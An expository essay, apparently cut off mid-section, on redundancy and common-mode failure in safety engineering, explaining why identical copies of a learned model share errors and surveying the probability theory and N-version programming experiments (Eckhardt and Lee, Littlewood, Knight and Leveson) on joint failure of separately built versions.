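# Redundant copies of a learned model, common-mode failure, and what makes a safety monitor different in kind

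## Redundancy, common-mode failure and learned models

In engineering, redundancy means giving a system more parts than it needs, so that it can keep working, or at least stop safely, when one fails. An airliner, for example, has several flight computers, although one could fly it. Redundancy depends on the duplicated parts failing independently, which designers usually assume without saying so, as Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. In a common-mode failure, two or more of these parts fail at the same time from the same cause, and the spares are then of no use.

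A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Neural networks are the best-known kind. Suppose a neural network steers a vehicle by computing an angle from each camera image, many times a second, and a motor turns the wheels to that angle. As a safeguard, a second computer could run a copy of the network, with the same weights, on the same images, and the vehicle would brake to a halt if the two angles ever differed by more than a small amount. This protects against one computer breaking, but not against an image that the network gets wrong, because the copy makes the same error and the two angles still agree.

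### Voting and monitoring

A channel is one of several complete paths from input to decision in a system. Engineers combine channels in two basic ways.

In a voting arrangement, three channels work on the same task and a simple device compares their outputs. If two agree and the third differs, the device passes on the answer they share. Numerical outputs rarely match to the last digit, so a system may take the middle value instead. Given steering angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 14.0 degrees, it uses 2.1, and the 14.0 has no effect. Ashmore and colleagues describe how the Boeing 777 selects the median of its flight computers' outputs. The Space Shuttle had four computers that could outvote one that disagreed, and a fifth, independent computer as a backup. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) offers the Shuttle's design as a pattern for AI systems.

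Two channels cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If one computes 2 degrees and the other 14, comparing them shows that there is an error but not which channel made it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the French aircraft, rail and car industries, that a system with two components can detect an error and go to a safe state, while a system with three may stay in operation.

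In the other arrangement, a main channel acts, and a second channel, the monitor, checks the main channel's output or situation and can stop or replace its action. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, uses this arrangement. Each of its flight control computers has a control channel and a monitoring channel that run different software. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the system treats the computer as failed and isolates it, and another computer that is already running takes over. The threshold and the delay keep small, brief differences between healthy channels from shutting a computer down.

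A monitor may only check that some property holds, for instance that the steering angle stays within a limit for the current speed, without repeating the whole calculation. But it always needs a fallback, the simpler action or controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an international technical report on AI in safety functions, gives two options, an alternative controller and a "null action" such as switching off the power. Switching off suits a factory press, but a vehicle on a motorway needs a fallback such as braking in lane. Braking takes distance, so detecting a concrete barrier two metres ahead is too late to prevent a crash. For machines that cannot stop at once, the report therefore calls for the monitor to act while the safe state can still be reached.

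### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reproduces definitions of all three. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure occurs when the unit stops doing what it should or does something else. For example, a cracked solder joint is a fault, the wrong steering angle that results is an error, and the car's departure from its lane is a failure.

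Whether duplication helps depends on where a fault comes from. A random fault is a physical breakdown that affects one unit at a time, such as a dead processor or a flipped bit in memory. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, calls the resulting failure a "random hardware failure". *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the standard's definition, which is a failure at a random time through some process of degradation in the hardware. *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, explains "random" as meaning that "your kit breaks". The word does not have its statistical meaning here.

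A systematic fault is a flaw of design, specification or training that is present in every copy. Under IEC 61508, a systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate it. Replacing the unit with an identical one leaves the fault in place.

Hardware can have both sorts of fault, but software has only the systematic sort, because programs don't wear out. A flaw is present in every installation from the day the programmer makes it. (A flipped bit can corrupt a stored program, but that is a fault of the memory.) *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the standard, explains that a program that fails on a given input will fail on that input every time. It adds that chance still has a place in the study of software, though some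 engineers conclude otherwise, because which inputs arrive, and when, can be random. The steering network may fail on every image of a certain sort while such images turn up unpredictably, so it makes sense to ask how probable a failure is, and how probable it is that two channels fail together.

Duplication protects against random faults because a breakdown in one computer usually doesn't affect the other. But hardware copies can also fail together. Ashmore and colleagues report a case on the A320 in which faulty air conditioning and a batch of parts that could not withstand the heat disabled both computers of one type, while computers of a different type kept control. Identical copies of a program always share the same faults. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that running such copies on identical inputs gives no protection against a common-mode failure of the software, and they trace several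 accidents and outages to this problem.

Giving each copy its own sensors helps a little. If one camera fails, only one copy receives bad images. But when both cameras work, they point at the same road, and Ashmore and colleagues expect only limited diversity from sensors that sample the same situation.

### Why a learned model's errors are systematic

A neural network belongs with ordinary software because of how engineers build it, even though nobody wrote its rules down and its behaviour can be hard to predict. In supervised learning, the most common method for tasks such as steering, engineers collect a large set of examples, each pairing an input with the output they want. The network is a function with adjustable weights. A training procedure changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. When the loss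 is low enough, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network. Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to models like this, which stop learning before the system goes into service.

From then on the network is a fixed calculation. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards report, many trained systems are deterministic in use, meaning that the same input gives the same output. The output of some models, including language models, is partly random, so two runs on the same input can differ. Even then, the weights determine the probabilities, and every copy has the same weights.

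A copy is a second instance of a learned model with the same weights, so it has all the same flaws. A version is a program or model that engineers build separately for the same task, with a different team, different data or only a different training run, and it may still share some flaws with other versions.

Delseny and colleagues divide the difference between the function designers want and the function they get into three errors. The approximation error arises because the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the wanted function exactly. The estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the world, so the best weights for the sample are not the best weights for the road. The optimization error arises because training may settle on weights that are not the best even for the sample. A copy has all three errors in the same amounts. On this account, a version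 that uses the same type of network and the same training data can differ from the original only in its optimization error, which is one theoretical reason to doubt that retraining alone makes a good safety check.

The errors that matter most in practice have a few sources, and one is a gap in the training data. If the steering network's examples contain no road works, its weights have not been fitted to them. The Bureau of Indian Standards report states that a model is incorrect where its training data leave out important cases. It adds that further training on common cases can move a model away from rare but real ones, so more data of the usual sort may make the gap worse.

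Wrong labels are another source of common-mode failure. A person or instrument supplies the wanted output for each training example, and if annotators have marked seams of tar as lane lines, training will fit the network to follow seams of tar. The annotators' instructions can also be wrong. Delseny and colleagues point out that the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. A data set labelled by that definition would be wrong even if the annotators applied it carefully.

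Training images can also contain misleading cues. Suppose almost every left-hand bend in them has a crash barrier on its outer side. A network that turns left when a barrier appears on the right will score well in training and in any test on similar images. The loss measures only how well the network steers, not whether it relies on the bend or the barrier. The network will then wrongly turn left on a straight road with a barrier on the right.

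Other errors appear only after installation, when the inputs are unlike anything in the training data, such as snow when the training footage shows only dry summers, or a new kind of road marking. The network still produces a steering angle, but whether that angle is acceptable depends on how well the network generalizes, which nobody has tested for such inputs. The Bureau of Indian Standards report warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so checking for low confidence scores is not a dependable way to detect these errors.

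Finally, the objective itself may be wrong. A loss that averages the difference between the network's steering angle and a human driver's gives a one-degree error beside a cliff the same weight as one in an empty car park. Training can then minimise this loss and still leave the largest errors where they do the most harm. Delseny and colleagues list how to write a loss that reflects safety as an open problem.

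### The steering network and its copy

If one of the two computers loses power, its output vanishes, the proposed safety check's comparison fails, and the vehicle brakes. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in one computer's memory and noticeably changes the steering angle, the comparison detects the error. The flip may also leave the angle unchanged, with no error to detect, since the Bureau of Indian Standards report describes deep neural networks as having low vulnerability to faults of this kind.

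Suppose the vehicle enters road works where workers have ground off the old lane markings, and in low sun the scars shine more brightly than the new paint. The network computes a steering angle of three degrees to the left, along the scars and towards a barrier. The copy receives the same image and applies the same weights, so it computes the same angle. The difference between the two outputs is zero, and the vehicle steers towards the barrier. A third copy would also produce the same angle, so a majority vote would not catch the error.

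Stronger voting rules do not change the outcome. The scheme that deVadoss and Artzt borrow from distributed computing tolerates *f* faulty channels, even malicious ones, if there are at least 3*f* + 1 channels in total, so four channels can tolerate one faulty channel. But if all four run copies of the steering network, the scarred road makes them all faulty at once. deVadoss and Artzt warn that identical copies could all fail in the same way, and they recommend models that differ in design and training.

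Carmakers have built systems close to both ends of this choice. In 2019 Tesla presented a driving computer with two separate machines, each with its own memory, storage and power supply. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful* (2019) reports that the two machines exchange driving plans and act if the plans agree, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said any part could fail and the car would keep driving. His claim is about random faults and leaves open whether both machines ran the same network. If they did, their agreement was no evidence that the plan was good. NVIDIA describes a different arrangement in its software for Mercedes-Benz cars, in which a learned system does the core driving and a parallel "classical" system, which normally means conventionally programmed software, acts as a safeguard. This is NVIDIA's own description, not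 a test result.

A conventional program is an attractive check because it does not share the network's weights, but a suitable one is hard to find. Delseny and colleagues observe that engineers mostly use learned models for tasks that no other method performs as well. If a conventional program could do all of the steering, there would often be no reason to use the network. The monitor may therefore have to do less than the network does, or do something different. Anyone who proposes to put a second copy beside a learned model faces two questions, which are what the copy protects against and what kind of check would protect against the rest.

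## What probability theory says about joint failure

Suppose a camera watches the danger area of a factory press, and a neural network decides from each image whether a hand is there. Two computers each run a copy of the network, and either can cut the power. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system, because one working channel is enough. A demand is one occasion on which a system must act correctly, including all the inputs on that occasion. Here a demand arises whenever a hand enters the danger area, and the system fails only if neither computer cuts the power.

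*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) studies the same arrangement in a protection system that shuts down an industrial plant. The steering vehicle has this arrangement too, since it brakes even if only one channel is right. More complicated arrangements, such as majority voting, raise further questions, but to answer them engineers must first know how often two channels fail on the same demand. All of these calculations count missed demands but not false alarms.

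### Two identical copies

The network in the press is a fixed calculation, so on any particular demand it either fails or succeeds. Write v(x) = 1 if it fails on demand x and v(x) = 0 if it succeeds, and let Q(x) be the probability that the next demand is x. The probability of failure on demand, *p*, is the chance that the network fails on a randomly drawn demand:

p = sum over all x of Q(x) · v(x)

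Only the choice of the next demand is random. A copy that receives the same image has the same v(x), so both copies fail on exactly the demands where one would fail alone. The probability of joint failure is therefore *p*. It would be *p*² if the failures were independent, meaning that one channel's failure did not change the chance of the other's, but when the channels are copies, one failure makes the other certain.

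Suppose each computer is out of order on one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), independently of the other, and the network misses one hand in 1,000 (10⁻³). A single computer then fails on about 1.1 × 10⁻³ of demands. With two computers, the chance that both are out of order is 10⁻⁴ · 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, but the network still misses one hand in 1,000, so the total failure rate falls by only 9%. A third computer would reduce the hardware part to 10⁻¹² and leave the network's error rate unchanged.

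### The beta factor

Safety engineers often describe dependence between channels with a single number, the beta factor. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. If each channel fails with probability *p* and beta is not tiny, the probability of joint failure is about beta times *p*.

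Even hardware rarely has a beta of zero. Littlewood cites 1981 work by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for betas between 0.07 and 0.4. In that range, both of the press's computers would be out of order on between 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, compared with 10⁻⁸ if they failed independently. Bourne and colleagues also considered a system that needs two working channels out of three and must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If failures were independent, each channel could fail on as many as 1.8% of demands. Allowing for common causes lowered that limit to 0.5%.

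For the errors of a network that runs as identical copies, beta is 1. For the press's channels, counting breakdowns and errors together, it is about 0.91, because the shared errors account for 10⁻³ of the 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the factory buys computers that break down a tenth as often, beta rises to 0.99, although joint failure has hardly changed. Littlewood notes more generally that making single channels more reliable may leave the common faults in place. Their share would then grow, and an engineer who reused an old beta would be too optimistic. He found little hard evidence on how often this happens.

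### Slightly different inputs

Suppose the two copies in the press have separate cameras a few centimetres apart. Let *r* be the probability that the second copy fails on its image, given that the first has failed on its image. If the first copy fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability *p* · *r*, so the second copy helps more when *r* is smaller.

Littlewood and his co-authors describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight ran faulty programs until they failed, then ran the same program again on a slightly altered input. Littlewood and colleagues report that the second run failed with a probability between 0 and 99%, depending on the fault. For the press, that range would put the probability of joint failure between 0 and 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, so a second run could prevent all failures or almost none.

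The range makes sense if each possible demand is a point in a space and each fault covers a region of it. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, note that researchers who mapped such regions in real programs found simple blocks but also thin lines and arrays of separate points. A small change in input usually moves a demand off a thin line but seldom out of a large block. A second camera will probably help if the network misses a hand because of a few noisy pixels. It is less likely to help if the network misses grey gloves against grey metal, because both cameras show a grey glove.

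Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran copies of the same software on two machines that were not exactly synchronised. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures occurred only when the operating system and other programs were in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at once. A network like the one in the press has no state of this kind, since its output depends only on the image and the weights. The 82% figure therefore doesn't apply to the network's own errors, though it may be a fair guide to crashes in the software around it.

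### Sampling twice from one model

When a model's output is partly random, as a language model's usually is, whether it fails on a given demand is random too, so a probability f(x) between 0 and 1 replaces v(x). Littlewood allows for such components, which may fail in conditions where they worked before. Two independent samples on the same demand both fail with probability f(x)².

A model's average error rate does not show whether drawing more samples will make joint failure less likely. Suppose two models each fail on one demand in 1,000 on average. The first is wrong 10% of the time on 1% of demands and always right on the rest. The chance that two of its samples both fail is 0.01 · 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, and each further sample divides that chance by ten. The second is always wrong on 0.1% of demands and always right on the rest. The chance that two of its samples both fail is 0.001 · 1² = 10⁻³,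 the same as for one sample, and further samples do not reduce it.

So far one correct sample has been enough, as it is for the press, where a single answer of "hand" cuts the power. When the output is the answer to a question, something has to choose between the samples, and a common choice is a majority vote. If each sample is wrong with probability *f*, at least two out of three are wrong with probability

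3f²(1 − f) + f³

When *f* = 0.1, a majority vote of three is wrong with probability 0.028, a clear improvement. When *f* = 0.6, the probability is 0.648, so the vote makes matters worse. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that as the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being wrong shrinks towards 0 on demands where *f* is below one half and rises towards 1 where *f* is above it. They were analysing separately written programs, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated samples from a model.

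Eckhardt and Lee treat a vote as failed whenever most voters are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. This is accurate for yes-or-no questions but somewhat pessimistic for open questions, where scattered wrong answers can leave the right one with the most votes.

### Separately built versions

If copies share every error, an alternative is to build a second version from scratch. Eckhardt and Lee, both at NASA, showed that programs written by independent teams do not necessarily fail independently, even under ideal conditions, contrary to what many engineers once expected.

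The theory starts from an imaginary population of all the versions that a given procedure could produce, and treats building a version as drawing one at random. The difficulty of a demand, written θ(x), is the chance that a randomly drawn version would fail on it. For example, if 1,000 neural networks are trained by the same procedure from different random starting weights, and 100 of them miss the hand in a certain image, the difficulty of that image is about 0.1. Difficulty depends on both the demand and the procedure, so the same image may have a different difficulty under another procedure.

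The derivation takes three steps.

1. A randomly drawn version fails on a random demand with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all demands, weighted by how often they occur.
2. On one particular demand x, two separately drawn versions both fail with probability θ(x) · θ(x) = θ(x)². On a fixed demand, then, they do fail independently.
3. On a random demand, both fail with the average of those squares, E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

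P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability of joint failure under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all demands that can occur are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unlikely in most applications.

Versions can fail independently on every single demand and yet not on a random one. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent overall, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 · 0.4² + 0.5 · 0.6² = 0.26, because tails on the first coin makes it more likely that the second condition holds. In the same way, one version's failure makes it more likely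 that the demand is a hard one.

For the press, suppose that 1% of demands, perhaps the ones with grey gloves, have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. One version fails with probability 0.01 · 0.1 = 10⁻³. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 · 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, and the variance in difficulty accounts for 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ of that. If the versions failed independently, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, so an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate joint failure by a factor of 100. The second version is still worth having, because it cuts failures to a tenth.

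How unevenly failures are spread determines how dependent they are, and a low failure rate does not prevent dependence. In the table below, a single version has the same failure rate in every row.

| Spread of difficulty | One version fails | Both versions fail | Second fails, if the first has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 on every demand | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| 0.1 on 1% of demands, 0 on the rest | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
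| 1 on 0.1% of demands, 0 on the rest | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1 |

In the last row, every version the method can produce fails on the same demands, so building a second version gains no more than copying the first. A training procedure would behave like this if a gap in its data or a wrong labelling rule caused every network it produced to fail on the same inputs.

The same mathematics applies to hardware. R. P. Hughes published a similar model in 1987. Littlewood explains that harsh operating conditions take the place of difficult inputs in Hughes's model. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

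Voting among versions suffers in a similar way. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable, in which difficulty was 0 on almost 99% of inputs and at most 0.1 on the rest, giving a single version an average failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If versions failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed spread, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. With another spread, which included a few inputs that most versions get wrong, seven versions did best and adding more made the system worse. These figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements, as Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on difficulty.

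Step 2 of the derivation also assumes that nothing links the two versions once they have been drawn, which is often untrue in real projects. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines one such link, where two teams write their versions separately but debug them with the same set of tests. Whether the tests expose a flaw is a matter of luck, and because the tests are the same, that luck affects both versions together.

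For the press, take one of the hard demands, and suppose that a version fails on it with probability 0.2 if its tests did not cover grey gloves and 0 if they did. If half of all test sets cover grey gloves, a version's average chance of failure is still 0.1. If each version has its own test set, both fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If they share one, both fail with probability 0.5 · 0.2² = 0.02. The probability of joint failure over all demands doubles, from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the versions are no longer independent even on a single demand. Popov and Littlewood allow that sharing tests can still be worthwhile. If tests are hard to write but easy to run, running all of them on both versions may remove enough extra faults to make up for the lost diversity.

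They add that the same formalism seems to fit any influence the versions share, such as a clarification or a wrong instruction that managers send to every team. A training set common to two networks looks like another case, since whatever it leaves out is missing from the training of both.

### Versions built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the software versions are built using the same method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to two methods, which might differ in programming language or testing method. What is hard for one method may be easy for the other.

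Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. On one demand, a version built by method A and a version built by method B both fail with probability θ_A(x) · θ_B(x). Averaging over demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is the average of the product of θ_A and θ_B minus the product of their averages. It is positive if demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A negative covariance makes joint failure less likely than it would be if A and B failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee's formula is the special case in which θ_A and θ_B are the same, so the covariance can't be negative.

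Suppose that method A trains networks on ordinary camera images and method B trains them on thermal camera images. For each method, 1% of demands have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0, so a version from either method fails with probability 10⁻³. The probability that a version from A and a version from B fail together depends on how many demands are hard for both.

- If the same demands are hard for both, the two versions fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, as if one method had produced them.
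- If the hard demands overlap only by chance, 1% of A's are also hard for B, which is one demand in 10,000. Joint failure has probability 10⁻⁴ · 0.1 · 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. The covariance is zero and the versions fail independently.
- If there is no overlap, they never fail together. The covariance is −10⁻⁶ and cancels the first term exactly.

Independence is a demanding standard here, because if just a tenth of A's hard demands are also hard for B, joint failure has probability 10⁻⁵, ten times what independence predicts. An overlap of that size is easy to imagine. For example, a thick grey glove blends into the metal in the ordinary image and also blocks the heat that the thermal camera needs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, concluded that claims of independence also seem unrealistic for channels that differ in function,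 as these two do.

Negative covariance is possible but hard to rely on. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from two sets of experimental data. Littlewood and colleagues report in their survey that the correlation was positive for Knight and Leveson's separately written programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers planted errors. They describe the negative case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

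Mixing methods is still a reasonable choice for a one-out-of-two system if the methods are equally good. The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares, so a mixed pair cannot, on average, do worse than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But if one method is weak, a mixed pair can do worse than two versions built with the better method. Suppose B has a difficulty of 0.5 on some demands that A handles perfectly, and 0.2 on the 1% that are hard for A, where A's difficulty is 0.1. Even though B's worst failures are on demands that A handles perfectly, the mixed pair fails with probability 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the figure for two versions built with A.

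With majority voting, using different methods doesn't guarantee fewer failures, even if the methods are equally good. Littlewood and colleagues note that cases can be constructed in which three versions from three methods do worse than three from a single method, which in turn do worse than three identical copies. For example, if 60% of versions fail on a demand (f = 0.6), three copies of one version fail on it with probability 0.6, while a vote of three different versions fails with probability 0.648.

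In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) applied the covariance formula to a nuclear reactor's protection system in which one channel contains software and the other is purely hardware. If one channel is equally likely to fail on every demand, the covariance is zero and the channels fail independently, even if the other's chance of failure varies. But the hardware was weaker on some types of demand than on others. Engineers could estimate its failure rate for each type, but they had only an overall rate for the software. Bishop and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which as many of the software's failures as possible occur on the types of demand where the hardware is weakest.

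This suits a learned model, because engineers may know its overall error rate without knowing where its errors occur. Suppose the second channel of the press is a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening that cuts the power when something breaks them. It misses 1% of hands in clean air and 20% in heavy dust, and 5% of demands occur in heavy dust, so its average miss rate is 1.95%. The network's error rate is 10⁻³. If its errors were independent of the dust, the probability of joint failure would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If they all occurred in dust, it would be 10⁻³ · 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. An engineer can defend the larger figure without knowing where the network fails. The calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently within each class of demand, so dust thick enough to defeat both would need its own class.

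### Average pairs and the pair in hand

The figure of 10⁻⁴ for two versions of one method is an average over all the pairs the method might produce. A factory installs one pair, and Popov and Strigini argue that the average is of limited use for deciding whether that pair is safe enough.

The press example shows why. The 1% of demands that are hard could be hard in either of two ways. In the first, each version fails on its own random tenth of them. Nearly every version then fails at a rate close to 10⁻³, and nearly every pair fails together at a rate close to 10⁻⁴. In the second, one version in ten has the same flaw and fails on all of the hard demands, while the others never fail. Then 99 pairs in 100 never fail together, and the remaining pair fails together on 1% of demands, 100 times the average across all pairs. The difficulty of each demand is the same in both cases, so Eckhardt and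 Lee's formula gives the same result for both, as does Littlewood and Miller's.

Popov and Strigini's own model works with whole faults. Each possible fault *i* has a probability p_i of being in a version and a probability q_i that a demand triggers it. If the faults do not overlap, the average failure rate is the sum of p_i · q_i for one version and the sum of p_i² · q_i for a pair. The average for a pair is therefore at most the average for one version multiplied by the largest p_i. In the press with a single flaw, that limit is 10⁻³ · 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, which equals the average for a pair. To calculate the spread between pairs, they also assume that teams make each mistake independently of the others. They admit that this assumption is false but believe it makes little difference to their main results. They describe the parameters as "unknown and unmeasurable in practice".

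An earlier paper, Popov and Strigini (1998), *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, considered a particular pair of versions. The covariance formula still holds, with each version's actual result on each demand, 1 for failure and 0 for success, in place of the difficulties. (For identical copies the covariance is p − p², so the joint failure probability is *p*.) Nobody knows these results for every demand, but engineers can test the two versions separately on different classes of demand, multiply the two failure rates within each class, and average the products. If testers at the press had treated grey gloves as a separate class, they would have found that each version fails on about a tenth of it, and the calculation would have given 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. Littlewood and colleagues expect some positive dependence to remain within each class, so they advise regulators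 to treat the result as the lowest joint failure probability that anyone may claim.

Engineers can seldom measure difficulty, because estimating it takes many versions built in the same way, and a project that can afford two programs usually can't afford fifty. Measuring it is easier for neural networks, at least small ones, because an engineer can retrain one many times and count how many of the resulting networks fail on each test image. The counts would apply only to that training procedure and to the kinds of image in the test set.

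The remaining option is to test the pair as a whole, which takes a long time. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, a system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. At the same rate, one in a million requires 4.6 million. If the two versions failed independently, testing each on 4,600 demands without a failure would support the same one-in-a-million claim, which explains much of the appeal of assuming independence. But if the pair actually fails together on one demand in 10,000, both versions could still pass their tests, and the claim would be wrong by a factor of 100.

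## Experiments with separately written programs

According to the formulas, two separately built versions may fail together often, rarely or never, so only measurement can show what real programs do. Software engineers began measuring this in the 1980s to test N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis had proposed in 1978. In this method, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the programs then run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

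Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" about the method was that if programmers work independently, there is a low probability that the faults left in their programs will cause similar errors at the same point in two or more versions. He wrote that the method's effectiveness depends on this. John Knight and Nancy Leveson quote him in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and point out that nobody can test the conjecture as it stands, because he put no number on "low probability". They tested the more definite claim that the versions fail independently, which some engineers already relied on.

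### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In an experiment published as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program. The program is part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, tests 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier project had used the same task, and difficulties in that project helped Knight and Leveson remove ambiguities from the specification.

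The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases in the earlier project. Each program computed 241 true-or-false values per case, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

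The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would occur even if the programs failed independently. To calculate how many, Knight and Leveson took each program's overall failure rate p_i and assumed that it applied equally to every case. The chance that no program fails on a case is then the product of all the (1 − p_i). Subtracting this, and the chance that exactly one program fails, from 1 leaves P, the chance that two or more fail. Over *n* cases the expected count is nP. Knight and Leveson did not print this number, but a blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), puts it at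 127. The gap between the actual count K and the expected count, in standard deviations, is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Knight and Leveson obtained z = 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Their calculation in effect assumes that all cases are equally difficult, so Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this result if some cases are harder than others.

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, so if the failures were independent, the two versions would be expected to share only about 0.3 failures. Version 20 would therefore have been little better than a copy of version 8 as a safeguard against version 8's errors.

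### What the programs got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosine of 1° is 0.99985 and the cosine of 0° is 1, so a program that rounds its numbers can treat different small angles as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

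Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point lies between the other two and 0° if it lies at one end. More than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found two explanations for the coincident failures. In some cases, programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, the errors were different, and sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, but caused failures on the same inputs because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once. Comparing the source code of two such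 programs would reveal no common mistake.

The task itself may also have exaggerated the dependence. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that its many "or" operations can hide errors. Suppose a condition is true if any one of many sets of points meets it. If a program misjudges one set, the error is visible only when no other set makes the condition true, which might happen in one case in ten. If two programs independently make such an error on 1% of cases, each fails visibly on 0.1% of cases. Both fail visibly with probability 0.01 · 0.01 · 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, ten times what independence predicts from their visible failure rates. Bishop estimates that this effect could raise coincident failures on the launch interceptor task by a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggests that the task may be close to a worst case.

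He also describes the opposite effect in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Some pairs of faults never made both programs fail on the same input, because one fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise, whereas N-version programming requires strict rules for developing the programs and keeping the teams apart. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six two-person teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance,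 of which only one pair was identical.

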